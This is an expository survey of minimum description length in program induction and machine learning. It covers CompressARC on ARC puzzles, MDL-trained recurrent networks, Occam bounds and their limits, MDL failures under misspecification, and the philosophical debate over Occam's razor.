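Searching for short programs is slow because the number of programs grows exponentially with length, and because it is hard to tell how close a program is to working. Changing one symbol can make a correct program's output wrong everywhere, so a search cannot rely on making small improvements. Ferré's system addresses this by scoring unfinished models, but it still has to try refinements one at a time.

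A neural network computes its output using thousands of adjustable numbers called weights. A small change in a weight usually makes a small change in the output, so gradient descent can improve all the weights at once. It calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the total error, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The same method could minimise a description length if that length also changes smoothly with the weights.

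### Random seeds as codewords

Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, apply this idea to the ARC grid puzzles with a system called CompressARC. They start by imagining the shortest program that prints every ARC puzzle, with any content allowed in the missing answer grids. A program that stores every cell is long, and its answers are arbitrary. A much shorter program has to exploit each puzzle's rule, and will presumably use the same rule to fill in the missing grid.

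Nobody can search all programs for the shortest, so CompressARC considers only programs that follow one template. For each puzzle, the template does three things:

1. It draws a list of random numbers, z, from the standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1), using a seed stored in the program.
2. It feeds z into a neural network, which gives a probability to every colour in every cell of every grid.
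3. It draws the colours from those probabilities, using a second stored seed, and prints the grids.

A seed is a number that fixes what a random-number generator will produce, so it can serve as a codeword. The sender tries seeds in order until one produces the right grid. Suppose the network gives each of the ten colours the same probability in every cell of a 3-by-3 grid. The right grid then turns up about once in a billion draws, and writing down a seed around a billion takes about 30 bits, the same as listing the nine colours directly. If the network instead gives the right colour a probability of 0.9 in every cell, the right grid turns up in 39 per cent of draws, and the seed takes about 1.4 bits. The expected length of the second seed is therefore close to −log₂ of the probability that the network gives to the known grids, which is called the cross-entropy.

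The first seed works in a similar way. The sender wants each number in z to come from a narrower bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and looks for a seed whose draw from the standard curve could pass for a draw from the narrower one. The expected length is close to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two curves, which for a single number is

$$\tfrac12\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right)$$

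nats. With μ = 0 and σ = 1 the number carries no information and takes no bits. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.1 it takes 3.3 bits, and with σ = 0.01 it takes 6.6, so each further decimal digit of precision adds 3.3 bits. This is the same compromise as rounding the constants in a formula, except that random noise does the rounding.

CompressARC minimises the sum of the two lengths:

$$\text{KL}(z) + \text{cross-entropy of the known grids}$$

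Both terms change smoothly with μ, σ and the weights, so gradient descent can reduce their sum. This sum is also the usual training objective of a variational autoencoder, a type of network that generates data from random numbers.

CompressARC solves a puzzle without writing the short program. Writing it would require finding seeds, and the number of attempts needed to find a seed grows exponentially with its length, reaching about 2¹⁰⁰ for a 100-bit seed. Liao and Gu skip this search because solving the puzzle requires only the seeds' expected length.

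### One code for all the grids

This is a strong form of joint encoding. The cross-entropy covers the example inputs and outputs and the test input, leaving out only the missing answer. The network generates both inputs and outputs from z rather than computing outputs from inputs, so z has to contain only one copy of whatever an input and its output have in common. Training also uses the test input, which a conditional code would leave out.

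However, CompressARC does not produce a program that a user could reuse. It fills in one grid and must be trained again for each new test input. It therefore solves the puzzles without quite doing program induction, although z can be surprisingly readable.

In one puzzle, light blue lines divide the grid into nine boxes. In the output, the corner boxes stay black, the middle box is magenta, and the colour of each of the other four depends on its direction from the centre. For every puzzle, z consists of up to 18 arrays, with entries for different combinations of examples, colours, directions, rows and columns. After training on this puzzle, 14 of them contained no information. The other four contained much the same parts a person would use to describe the puzzle. One recorded the rows with blue lines in each example, another recorded the columns, a third paired the four colours with the four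 directions, and the last singled out magenta and light blue.

The network also reached the answer in stages. After 50 training steps, it had copied the blue lines into the missing grid. After 200, it had filled the spaces between them with blobs of colour, and after 350, the blobs had the right colours for their directions.

Liao and Gu call this a lucky run. In some repetitions, one of the four necessary arrays lost all its information early, and the network then usually failed. They tried forcing every array to keep a minimum amount of information, but never saw an array recover after losing its information, so gradient descent can evidently get stuck much as a greedy search does.

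### What the network solved

CompressARC starts with random weights for each puzzle and trains for 2,000 steps, which takes about 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card. It may give two answers. It solved 34.75 per cent of the 400 training puzzles and 20 per cent of the 400 evaluation puzzles, compared with the 14.8 per cent of evaluation puzzles that Ferré's system solved completely. On the evaluation puzzles, the score developed like this:

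| Training steps | Minutes per puzzle | Solved with 2 answers | Solved with 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1.25% | 3.00% |
| 500 | 5 | 15.00% | 21.50% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 19.25% | 28.75% |
| 1,500 | 15 | 21.50% | 31.75% |
| 2,000 | 21 | 20.00% | 33.75% |

After 1,000 steps, CompressARC's score with two answers barely changed, but the number of puzzles with the right answer among the first thousand candidates kept rising. CompressARC picks its answers mainly by how often the network has produced them during training, and for about one puzzle in seven this rule did not select a correct grid that was among the candidates.

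For comparison, Liao and Gu trained a U-Net, a standard image-processing network, on each puzzle alone. It solved three of the evaluation puzzles (0.75 per cent), far fewer than CompressARC. But the U-Net has a general-purpose design, has no KL term, and predicts outputs from inputs without describing the inputs. It also automatically scored zero on any puzzle whose output differs in size from its input. Because of these differences, the comparison does not establish how much of CompressARC's success comes from minimising description length. The most useful ablation would train CompressARC's own network without the KL term, but the paper does not include it.

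Results from other small networks suggest that training on the test puzzles matters a great deal. ARC Prize (2025) analysed the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a network that scored about 40 per cent without a description-length objective, and found that most of its performance came from learning the puzzles in the evaluation. A version trained only on those puzzles still scored 31 per cent. ARC Prize considers this approach fundamentally similar to CompressARC's. The Tiny Recursive Model, with about 7 million weights, reached about 45 per cent according to ARC Prize. Both models learn from many puzzles at once, whereas CompressARC learns from only one.

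### How much the architecture supplies

CompressARC has no training data beyond the puzzle, but its network has a good deal of knowledge about ARC built in. Reordering the examples, swapping colours, or flipping or rotating the grids in z changes the network's output in the same way. The network therefore starts with no preference among colours or orientations, and expressing one takes bits in z. Special layers shift a grid by one cell or carry information across it in eight directions. The system treats black separately, because it is usually the background, and leaves out colours that do not occur in the puzzle. If every example output has the same size as its input, the system also fixes the size of the answer in advance.

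Liao and Gu say they used the training puzzles to improve the design, and they believe that particular layers account for particular abilities. The network can crop, fill in gaps and join dots with lines, but it can't count, rotate a shape, move one over a long distance or repeat an operation many times. Its limits thus resemble those of a hand-written domain-specific language.

They argue that an elaborate network design is worth the extra bits if it shortens enough seeds, because the program that prints all the puzzles defines the network only once but needs new seeds for every puzzle. The same reasoning justifies adding a function to a library. The argument is sound, but nobody measured the length of the code that defines the network, and the designers chose that code after seeing puzzles of the same kind. The score is therefore best read as a result for description length combined with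 a prior built for ARC.

### The weights are missing from the total

The template also contains a separate set of 76,000 network weights for each puzzle, which CompressARC's objective does not count. At 16 bits each, the weights take 1.2 million bits, while the seven known grids of a typical puzzle take at most about 21,000 bits without a model. A program that stored the weights this way would be more than fifty times as long as one that stored the grids directly.

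The paper's main text justifies counting only the seeds by saying that they make up most of the program. An appendix, however, calls it "somewhat reckless" to leave out the weights, given how many bits they contribute. In the blog post *arc agi without pretraining*, Liao and Gu derive the method with a third seed for the weights, then explain that their implementation omits it. They acknowledge that this lets the network memorise, but do not know how much it matters. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's contest, says the method's loss includes a penalty on the network, which is true of the derivation but not of the system that produced the scores.

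Because the network is symmetric, it has to treat all colours other than black alike, and all the examples alike, if z contains no information. It therefore can't reproduce a particular puzzle from its weights alone. It has to get the distinctions between colours and between examples from z, where each one adds bits.

Once z supplies coordinates, however, the weights can store a pattern without adding to the measured length. This seems to have happened in a puzzle about drawing a box around a shape. Between steps 600 and 1,000, the array with an entry for every cell lost most of its information, but the network's answer stayed the same. Liao and Gu believe that the weights had memorised the pattern, using the row and column arrays as coordinates. The measured length fell because the information had moved into the weights, where the objective does not count it.

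The objective also differs from a code length in that Liao and Gu give errors in the known grids more weight than the KL term, because this worked well. Ferré's rehearsal factor has a similar effect.

### Counting every part of the network

Researchers have also built networks whose own size counts in full towards the description length. *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lan, Geyer and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea back at least to Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp, who in 1993 minimised the total bits needed to describe a network's weights and its errors. The 2021 paper's networks are recurrent, meaning they read a sequence one symbol at a time and feed some of their values into the next step as memory.

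Their code for a network states the number of units, the function each unit computes, and every connection with its weight. A unit's function takes no extra bits if it is linear and 8 if it is a step function. Each weight is a fraction, which takes fewer bits when its numerator and denominator are small. In the Elias gamma code, which is similar to theirs, the two numbers in 1/10 take 8 bits together, and those in 1,117/50,000 take 52, although the second fraction is smaller.

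This length jumps whenever a connection or a digit is added, so gradient descent cannot minimise it. Lan and colleagues instead use a genetic algorithm that randomly changes a population of 125,000 networks over 25,000 generations, favouring those with the shortest total description.

One task was to predict the next symbol in strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. The training set had 500 strings with at most 22 a's, and the test set had about a thousand longer strings. The best network counted with a single unit, adding one for each a and subtracting one for each b, and predicted the end of the string when the count reached zero. It is small enough that the researchers could prove its probabilities correct to within one in a million for strings of any length. None of the 84 configurations of standard recurrent networks correctly predicted every symbol that the preceding ones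 determine. On the test strings, the best of them used 0.51 bits per symbol, about twice the optimal 0.26.

Another network, trained on the 400 pairs of numbers up to 20, learned to add binary numbers, and it provably adds any two numbers. The best standard network got 79 per cent of the test digits right.

The method did less well when the task required more complicated memory. To check strings with both round and square brackets, a network needs a stack, which records the order of the open brackets. Lan and colleagues built such a network by hand, and its total description was 147,804 bits long. The genetic algorithm found only an imperfect network, with a description of 148,497 bits. The correct network was therefore better by the criterion, but the search failed to find it. A partial stack may be useless, in which case gradual improvements would not lead to a complete one.

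### Does the penalty keep a correct network correct?

To separate the criterion from the search, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, started from networks that already solved the task and watched whether further training spoiled them. They compared MDL with L1 and L2 regularisation, the usual penalties against overfitting, which add up the absolute or squared sizes of the weights. The following figures show how many more bits the final networks needed for test strings than the theoretical optimum, in per cent:

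| Task | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of bracket | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Two kinds of bracket | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Nested additions | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| A fragment of English | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

(The value can fall slightly below zero because the test set is finite.) L1 and L2 let the networks grow and memorise the training strings. Abudy and colleagues explain that a small weight can still hold a lot of information in its later digits. In principle, a single weight could encode a whole text.

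They conclude that MDL selects perfect solutions over approximations, but their figures for two kinds of bracket show an exception. MDL selected a perfect network of 490 bits when the genetic algorithm could change only the weights, but an imperfect one of 327 bits when it could also change the wiring. The smaller network saves 163 bits and needs only about 9 more to encode the training strings, so it is the better choice under MDL. With enough further strings, the extra encoding bits would exceed the 163 saved, and MDL would favor the perfect network. On the English fragment, the network that MDL selected assigned zero probability to a symbol that could occur.

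Counting every bit is also slow. Each run of the genetic algorithm used 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours, while the gradient-descent experiments together took less than an hour on a personal computer. CompressARC searches quickly but doesn't count the bits needed to describe its weights. Under certain conditions, the missing term would be an L2 penalty on the weights. The objection about hidden digits would not apply then, because the derivation adds random noise to the weights, which destroys their later digits. No one has yet tested such a penalty on CompressARC.

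### Programs made of learned operations

A network can also learn its own small programming language. In *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation*, Baek, Lee and colleagues (2026) present the Neural Theorizer (NEO), which learns from pairs of observations, such as a grid before and after an object has moved. The pairs have no labels showing which moves exist or which pairs follow the same program. One part of the network picks an operation from a numbered list, another carries it out, and the two repeat this until the result matches the second observation. The program therefore encodes the second observation given the first.

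In the grid test, the basic moves were up, down, left and right. The training programs had up to three moves, and some moves occurred only in combination with others. NEO had to infer a program from one new input-output pair and apply it to another input. In the hardest setting, it succeeded on 93.3 per cent of unseen combinations and 84.5 per cent of programs with four to eight moves. Networks that represented each program as a single, indivisible code scored zero on both. In a test with multiplication by 2, 3, 5 and 7, NEO succeeded on 34.5 per cent of unseen combinations, and on 75.9 per cent when it could sample 1,024 candidate programs for each pair.

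Baek and colleagues attribute the choice of program length to MDL. NEO measures the error E after each number of steps k and picks the k that minimises

$$\lambda^k E_k$$

where λ is greater than 1. This is not a count of bits. In a two-part code, a further operation takes a fixed number of bits and has to save at least as many. In NEO it has to reduce the error by a fixed percentage, however large or small the error is.

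The settings that produced the results are harder to reconcile with the principle. In the two harder versions of the grid test, λ was 0.95, which mildly favoured longer programs because NEO would accept another step even if it raised the error by up to 5 per cent. The other experiments used values between 0.99 and 1.05. With λ = 1.2, a real penalty on length, NEO recovered only 21 per cent of the basic moves, and its success on unseen combinations fell from above 90 per cent to 16 per cent.

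This is probably because the formula counts the steps of a program but not the list of operations. A network trained to use few steps can store "left, left, down" as one operation, which shortens the program but lengthens the list. A full description length, like the one DreamCoder minimises, would include the bits for the list and could favour the four simple moves. NEO's success is good evidence for building programs from reusable parts, but weak evidence for choosing the shortest program.

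### Asking a language model for the program

Language models can write a short program directly instead of searching through weights. In *The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a model receives a sequence of data and has to write the shortest program that prints it exactly. Nobody can compute the minimum length, but it is easy to measure the length of a working program and compare it with the output size of ordinary compression software.

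The sequences came from audio, text and DNA, and from randomly generated programs. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, two leading models of 2024, did poorly on both the real and the artificial data. Models that the researchers trained on artificial sequences compressed new sequences of that kind better than earlier methods, but the improvement carried over poorly to real data. Language models have become far better programmers since then, so the two older models' scores are a poor guide to what is possible in late 2026. Real recordings will remain difficult for any model because they contain noise that no short program can reproduce.

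## How many examples does the principle need?

For a 14-bit program such as x + 3 in the toy language, fitting 127 random examples is enough to be 95 per cent confident that the program gives the wrong output on at most 10 per cent of inputs. The figure comes from the Occam bound, which goes back to a 1987 paper by Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth. The bound requires correct outputs, random examples from the same source as the later inputs, and a prefix code that somebody chose before seeing the examples. It assumes nothing about which programs are plausible.

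### Deriving the Occam bound

Yang and colleagues include a short proof in their paper on recursive language models. It starts with a single program that is wrong on a share ε of inputs. Each random example misses the program's mistakes with probability 1 − ε, so the program fits all n examples with probability

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n \le e^{-\varepsilon n}$$

A program that is wrong on 10 per cent of inputs survives 127 examples about once in 650,000 attempts. But a learner chooses among a great many programs, and one of them might fit by luck. The Kraft inequality limits this risk. Allow each program of L bits a probability δ2^(−L) of fitting by luck. The shares 2^(−L) add up to at most 1, so the probability that any bad program fits is at most δ. Setting e^(−εn) equal to δ2^(−L) and solving for ε gives

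$$\varepsilon = \frac{L\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, every program that fits all n examples has an error of at most this size. For L = 14 and δ = 0.05, the numerator is 9.7 + 3.0 = 12.7, so guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 at this confidence takes 127 examples. (Using the exact (1 − ε)^n instead of e^(−εn) reduces this to 121.) Each extra bit of program length adds about seven examples, and raising the confidence to 99.9 per cent adds about 40.

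The number of examples needed grows only in proportion to L, so a very general language can be practical. Yang and colleagues point out that a class with a million times as many candidates adds only about 20 bits. At an error of 10 per cent, those bits require 138 more examples, which hardly matters to someone who has thousands.

### Tasks with three examples

With only three examples, the bound is too weak to be useful. For a 14-bit program, it limits the error to 12.7/3, or 423 per cent. The exact form gives 98.5 per cent, which is no more useful. Ferré's model for the puzzle with two squares takes 168.7 bits, so the bound would require about 1,200 examples. His rehearsal factor counts each example a hundred times, but that doesn't increase the number of examples in the bound. Yet 57 of the 69 models that fitted the examples of an evaluation puzzle were also right on the test grids, so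 something other than the bound must explain their success.

In the toy language, a program of 14 bits or fewer has room for at most four x's, so it computes a polynomial of degree four or less. Two different such polynomials agree on at most four inputs. Any wrong program this short is therefore wrong on at least 252 of the 256 inputs, and the probability that it fits three random examples is at most (4/256)³, or one in 262,144. The language has only 1,331 programs this short, so the probability that any wrong one fits is at most about half a per cent.

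The Occam bound has to allow for languages in which a wrong program agrees with the right one on nine inputs out of ten. The toy language has no such programs of 14 bits or fewer, which is why three examples narrow the choice so much. Adding conditionals would allow such programs, for instance "if x is below 230, return x + 3, otherwise return 0". When there are only a few examples, most of the knowledge therefore has to be built into the language. Ferré's patterns for rectangles, masks and symmetries supply this knowledge for grids, because the people who design the puzzles think in much the same terms.

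Well-chosen examples can also replace a larger number of random ones. A system that picks its own questions, as Chan and Cotterell's does, may need only a few examples, but this bound doesn't apply to them because they aren't random.

### A learner that can be measured term by term

Ganeshan's study of integer sequences shows how many examples a two-part learner uses in practice. Each new term is an example, and the learner's recurrences have the form

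$$p_0(n)\,s_n + p_1(n)\,s_{n+1} + \dots + p_r(n)\,s_{n+r} = 0$$

where each p is a polynomial in n of degree d or less, with whole-number coefficients. The order r is the number of earlier terms that determine the next one. The Fibonacci rule has r = 2 and d = 0. The factorials have r = 1 and d = 1, because the number that multiplies the previous term changes with n.

Ganeshan calls the first term at which a rule takes fewer bits than the stored terms the discovery point, and predicts it with the formula

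$$(r+1)(d+1) + s + r$$

The first part of the formula counts the unknown coefficients. To avoid overfitting, the learner requires s = 2 more equations than unknowns, and the final r is added because n terms supply only n − r equations. For Fibonacci the formula gives 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 terms, and the learner finds the rule at the seventh term. Of 61 classical sequences, 46 have a recurrence of this kind. The formula was exact for 41 of them and one term off for the other five.

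This accuracy follows partly from the set-up, since the safeguard doesn't let the learner adopt a rule any earlier. In Ganeshan's code, the first five Fibonacci numbers take 25 bits to store, so the 22-bit rule is already shorter at the fifth term. Storing the first seven takes 41 bits. A more informative result is that the learner never had to wait longer than the safeguard required, because the rule was the shorter description by then in all 46 sequences.

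Larger numbers take more bits to store, but they don't speed up discovery. The first 34 whole numbers take 315 bits and the first 34 factorials take 3,519, yet the learner finds both rules at the seventh term. Ganeshan also multiplied the Fibonacci numbers by factors of up to a trillion. Storage grew from 759 bits to 3,377, and the rule grew from 22 bits to 98 because it includes the two starting terms, which were also larger. The rule's length stayed at 2.9 per cent of the storage throughout.

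The same is true of the toy language. If every number takes B bits, the program x + 3 takes 6 + B bits and saves B bits on each pair. For any B above 6, the program gives a shorter encoding than the table once there are two pairs.

### Wrong rules that fit the beginning

A deceptive prefix is an opening stretch that fits a shorter, wrong rule, so the learner finds that rule first. Ganeshan built sequences by repeating alternating blocks of odd length p, such as 0101010. The learner always adopted the rule "repeat every two terms" at term 7, dropped it at term p + 1, and found the true rule at term 2p + 3. For a block of 15 digits, it kept the wrong rule until term 16 and then had no rule until term 33. The false start doesn't delay the true rule, since the formula gives 2p + 3 for a recurrence of order p, but it does give the user a confident wrong answer during part of the wait.

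Longer rules mislead the learner more often. Random periodic sequences of 0s and 1s never misled it when their period was four or less, but 27.5 per cent did at period six and 45 per cent at period twelve. The overall rate of 21.8 per cent falls to 14.3 per cent under a stricter version of the code.

Ganeshan then ran the learner on 20,000 sequences from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, using 30 terms of each. At the thirtieth term, the learner had a recurrence for 2,780 of them. It had kept its first rule for 2,465 of these, and the formula predicted the discovery point exactly for 91.9 per cent of that group. It had changed its rule for the other 315, and the formula predicted none of their discovery points exactly.

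Another 1,887 sequences had fitted a recurrence at some earlier point but fitted none at term 30. Thirty terms may have been too few to find the true rule, so Ganeshan tried again with every term the encyclopedia lists for each sequence. Only 29 of the sequences then fitted a recurrence. Another 1,698, or 90 per cent, fitted none even with 40 or more terms, and the remaining 160 had too few terms to decide.

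Ganeshan's summary describes this as 90 per cent of all sequences that fit a rule on some opening stretch. That is too high, because the 1,887 had already lost their rule by term 30. Counting the 2,780 that still had one, about 40 per cent of the sequences that ever fitted a rule ended up without one. This is still a high rate of false discoveries for a learner that demands two spare equations. The result covers only recurrences of order six or less and degree four or less. A short program can print the primes, for example, but they have no such recurrence.

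Prior knowledge can make up for missing terms here too. Ganeshan gave three language models from 2024 and 2025 the first 20 terms of sequences with simple recurrences and asked for the next three. Llama 3.3 70B was right on five of the six sequences it reported recognising and on none of the other 14. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got four of the seven it didn't recognise right, and recognition made little difference to GPT-4o. The samples are tiny, but Llama's results suggest that it was remembering famous sequences more than inferring rules.

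### Convergence when the truth is among the candidates

A learner that keeps receiving data will eventually predict well if the true source is one of its candidates. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, prove this for sequences that arrive one symbol at a time. The learner has a finite or countably infinite list of candidates, each of which gives probabilities for the next symbol. It predicts with the candidate whose two-part description of the data so far is shortest. With probability 1, its predictions converge to the true probabilities. The symbols don't have to be independent.

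But convergence can be very slow. The total expected squared error over the whole sequence is at most a constant times 2^L, where L is the length of the true candidate's description. If L = 14, 2^L is 16,384, while the bound for a mixture like Solomonoff's is 9.7.

Counting mistakes shows where the difference comes from. Suppose every candidate program predicts each symbol with certainty. The two-part learner uses the shortest program that still fits, so each mistake eliminates one program no longer than the true one, and there may be almost 2^L of these. In a weighted vote, each mistake eliminates programs with at least half of the remaining weight. The true program has weight 2^(−L) and is never eliminated, so there can be at most L mistakes.

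Poland and Hutter show that the number of mistakes can actually grow exponentially with description length. In their example, the true sequence consists of 1s forever, and each rival candidate prints a different number of 1s and then 0s forever. With 1,024 candidates of equal description length, each description takes 10 bits. A learner that breaks ties badly can always pick the program in which the 0s start at the next symbol, and be wrong 1,023 times in a row. A weighted vote among the candidates would make at most ten mistakes.

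The principle usually does better on independent data. In another of Poland and Hutter's examples, the learner has to recognise a fair coin among coins with smaller and smaller biases. The total error is again exponential in L, but it consists of tiny errors spread over an enormous number of tosses, which they consider tolerable in practice.

Good predictions also don't guarantee the right program. Suppose the true program prints 0s forever and takes 3 bits, and another program takes 1 bit and gives the t-th symbol a probability of 2^(−t) of being 1. Encoding an endless run of 0s with the 1-bit program takes less than 1.8 bits, so the total description stays below 2.8 bits. The learner therefore never switches to the true program, although its predictions become as good as the true program's.

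### When no candidate is right

More data may not help at all if every candidate is wrong. Grünwald and Langford prove in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* that, in this case, two-part MDL can keep choosing a bad candidate however many examples it is given, even though a better one has a short description.

Zhu and Srebro (2025) give a simpler version of the construction in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*. Labels are true or false, and each input is an endless list of yes-or-no features. Each candidate rule copies one feature. Feature 0 matches the label 80 per cent of the time and every other feature matches it 70 per cent of the time, with independent errors. Naming feature number k takes a little over log₂ k bits.

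After 1,000 examples, the rule for feature 0 has made about 200 errors, and listing them takes about 722 bits. Any other rule has a probability of 0.7^1000, or about 2^(−515), of being right on all 1,000 examples. The list of features is endless, so one of the first 2^515 or so probably has a perfect record, and naming it takes little more than 515 bits. The learner chooses this rule because its encoding is shorter, even though it will be wrong on 30 per cent of new inputs and the rule for feature 0 on only 20 per cent. With 10,000 examples, both encodings are about ten times as long, so the learner still chooses a rule with the higher error rate.

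The Occam bound still holds in this case. For a 515-bit rule that fits 1,000 examples, it allows an error of up to 36 per cent. More examples never improve the guarantee, because the length of the chosen rule grows as fast as the number of examples.

The candidates are all wrong because the code treats a rule's errors as pure chance, but here the other features contain information about them. A majority vote of enough features would almost never be wrong, but the candidates don't include one. If the best rule's errors were pure chance, two-part MDL would eventually find that rule, though no fixed number of examples would be enough for every language and source.

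Grünwald and Langford showed that the error can exceed the best candidate's by up to 16 percentage points. Zhu and Srebro found the exact worst case. If the best candidate has error rate q, and H(q) is the number of bits per example needed to list its errors, the limiting error can approach but not exceed

$$1 - 2^{-H(q)}$$

This is always below one half if q is, so the chosen rule is still better than guessing.

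Many program-induction systems require a program to fit every example. Manoj and Srebro (2023), in *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length*, analyzed such a learner when it uses a universal language and a random share q of the labels is wrong. The shortest program that fits behaves like the true program combined with a pseudo-random function that flips some of its answers. A seed selects a function that makes the right flips on the examples, much like the seeds in CompressARC. Storing the seed takes fewer bits than storing the inputs whose labels are wrong. But the function also flips a share q of the answers on new inputs, where the flips match the wrong labels only by chance. The program's answer then disagrees with the label when either the answer is flipped or the label is wrong, but not both, so its error approaches 2q(1 − q).

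| Error of the best candidate | Worst case for two-part MDL | Perfect fit to random noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.4% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 27.8% | 18.0% |
| 20% | 39.4% | 32.0% |

The worst-case constructions are artificial, but Grünwald and Roos report that Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen found the same failure in ordinary linear regression in 2017. Even with a finite number of models, where MDL eventually finds the best one, it could choose very bad ones at fairly large sample sizes.

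### Giving the program's length more weight

The proposed repairs all make long programs less attractive. Grünwald and Langford prove that a learner avoids the problem if it minimises a version of the Occam bound that allows for errors:

$$\text{error rate on the examples} + \sqrt{\frac{L\ln 2 + \ln n}{2n}}$$

In the example with 1,000 inputs, the rule with the perfect record scores 0.43. If the rule for feature 0 takes 3.3 bits, it scores 0.27 and wins.

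Zhu and Srebro keep the two-part message but multiply the program's length by a factor that grows with the number of examples, ideally at about the rate of √n. With 1,000 examples the factor is about 32. The perfect-looking rule then scores over 16,000 and the rule for feature 0 about 830. The factor must not grow as fast as n itself, or the learner may ignore the data and keep a short, bad rule. (Ferré's rehearsal factor shifts the weight the other way, which in the worst case is safe only if some candidate makes no errors.)

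Grünwald and Roos describe a third method, Safe Bayesian, which multiplies the length of the data by a factor η and learns η from the data. Standard MDL can't choose η by itself.

When one of the candidates is right, these repairs need more examples to select it. With a factor of √n, x + 3 would beat the lookup table at the fourth pair instead of the second. The ordinary two-part code is therefore better for a task with a handful of clean examples, and the repairs make sense for large, noisy data sets whose true rule the language probably can't express.

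### Inputs unlike the examples

None of these guarantees covers inputs from a different source. Yang and colleagues give the example of recognising strings of some 0s followed by the same number of 1s. Suppose the learner sees every string of up to four digits with its correct label. Only 01 and 0011 are positive, so the rule "accept 01 and 0011" fits perfectly and may well be shorter than a rule that counts digits. But the "accept 01 and 0011" rule rejects every longer string that it should accept. Further examples of four digits or fewer would never reveal the mistake, because the learner has already seen them all.

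The main case is a language model that works through a calculation in steps. With chain-of-thought, the model writes all its steps into one growing text and can read the whole text at every step. A recursive model solves each subtask in a fresh text that contains only the subtask, then passes back the answer. The chain-of-thought model can imitate the recursive one with a description that is longer by at most a constant factor (plus a constant), so the Occam bound gives nearly as strong a guarantee for both.

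The bound doesn't show which rule each model will learn. Suppose the shortest rule that reads the whole text is shorter than any rule that reads only the subtask. Yang and colleagues prove that removing the surrounding text must then sometimes change this rule's answer to the subtask. Otherwise the rule would also work on the subtask alone, contradicting the assumption that every subtask-only rule is longer.

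They tested this with small networks, some recursive and some using chain of thought, that evaluated nested arithmetic expressions. Both kinds were right at least 99.6 per cent of the time when the worked calculations were no longer than those in training. At 1.25 to 1.5 times the maximum training length, the recursive model scored 99.3 per cent and the chain-of-thought model 24.5 per cent. At more than five times the training maximum, they scored 76.4 and 9.7 per cent respectively.

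Another experiment used training data in which an intermediate value in the text always equalled the final answer. When the test broke this link, the chain-of-thought model copied the intermediate value 92.7 per cent of the time and was right on 7 per cent of the expressions. The recursive model, which had no access to the value, was right on 87.3 per cent.

The experiments trained these networks by gradient descent rather than by searching for the shortest description, so they illustrate the theorem but don't test MDL directly. They show how much a restriction can help when the examples can't rule out a shortcut. The restriction was safe because the researchers knew that the answer to a subtask never depends on the text around it.

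## Is a shorter program more likely to be true?

Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simpler of two hypotheses if everything else is equal, takes its name from the medieval philosopher William of Ockham. People have relied on it for centuries without agreeing on what justifies it, as Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, point out. Part of the disagreement comes from treating three different claims as one:

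- The world is simple, so the true hypothesis is probably short.
- Preferring short hypotheses is a good policy, whether or not the world is simple.
- A short hypothesis that fits many examples is unlikely to fit them by accident.

The guarantees for MDL rest only on the claim that a wrong short program is unlikely to fit the examples by accident, which follows from counting because there are few short programs. With three examples, those guarantees are too weak to use. Anyone who still trusts the shortest program is also assuming that the right program is short in the chosen language. That assumption is narrower than assuming that the whole world is simple, but counting can't prove it.

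### Few programs or short programs?

"Occam's Razor", the 1987 paper by Blumer and colleagues, proves the Occam bound using only the fact that there are few short programs. Suppose someone picks 1,024 programs at random, each a million bits long, before seeing any examples, and gives each a 10-bit codeword. If one of them fits 100 random examples, the bound gives 95 per cent confidence that it is wrong on at most 10 per cent of inputs, which is the same guarantee that a program 10 bits long would get.

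The computer scientist Judea Pearl made this point in 1978, noting that any other set with equally many hypotheses would have given identical results, as Sterkenburg (2023) recounts in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*. Keinath-Esmail and Louis quote Pearl's conclusion that "no logical argument can possibly connect simplicity with credibility". *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, a note by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, derives a guarantee of the same kind for programs whose serial numbers are prime. The proof works because there are few enough of these programs, even though most of them are very long when the sample is large. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) concludes that the 1987 paper isn't really about Occam's razor.

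The philosopher Daniel Herrmann proves a formal version of the objection in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020). He shows that an "Anti-Occam" learner, which chooses only among the most complex hypotheses, needs no more examples than a learner that chooses among equally many simple ones. He argues that if the original theorem supported preferring simple hypotheses, this one would support preferring complex ones.

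Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that there is often no most complex hypothesis, because the same function can always be written in a longer way. Their more important point is that a program must first fit the examples. Almost certainly none of the 1,024 very long random programs would, so their guarantee would never apply. A search from short to long can keep raising its limit, and it eventually reaches the true program if the language can express it. Keinath-Esmail and Louis agree with Herrmann that this doesn't make short programs more credible. It makes length a convenient way to order the search, and in principle another ordering would also work if it has a starting point and includes every program.

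Pedro Domingos had made a similar distinction in 1999. He accepted that if two models predict new data equally well, the simpler one is preferable because people find it easier to understand. But he rejected the idea that if two models fit the known data equally well, the simpler one is likely to predict better. In the toy language, for example, both x + x and x + 3 fit the pair (3, 6) perfectly, but the shorter program is the wrong one.

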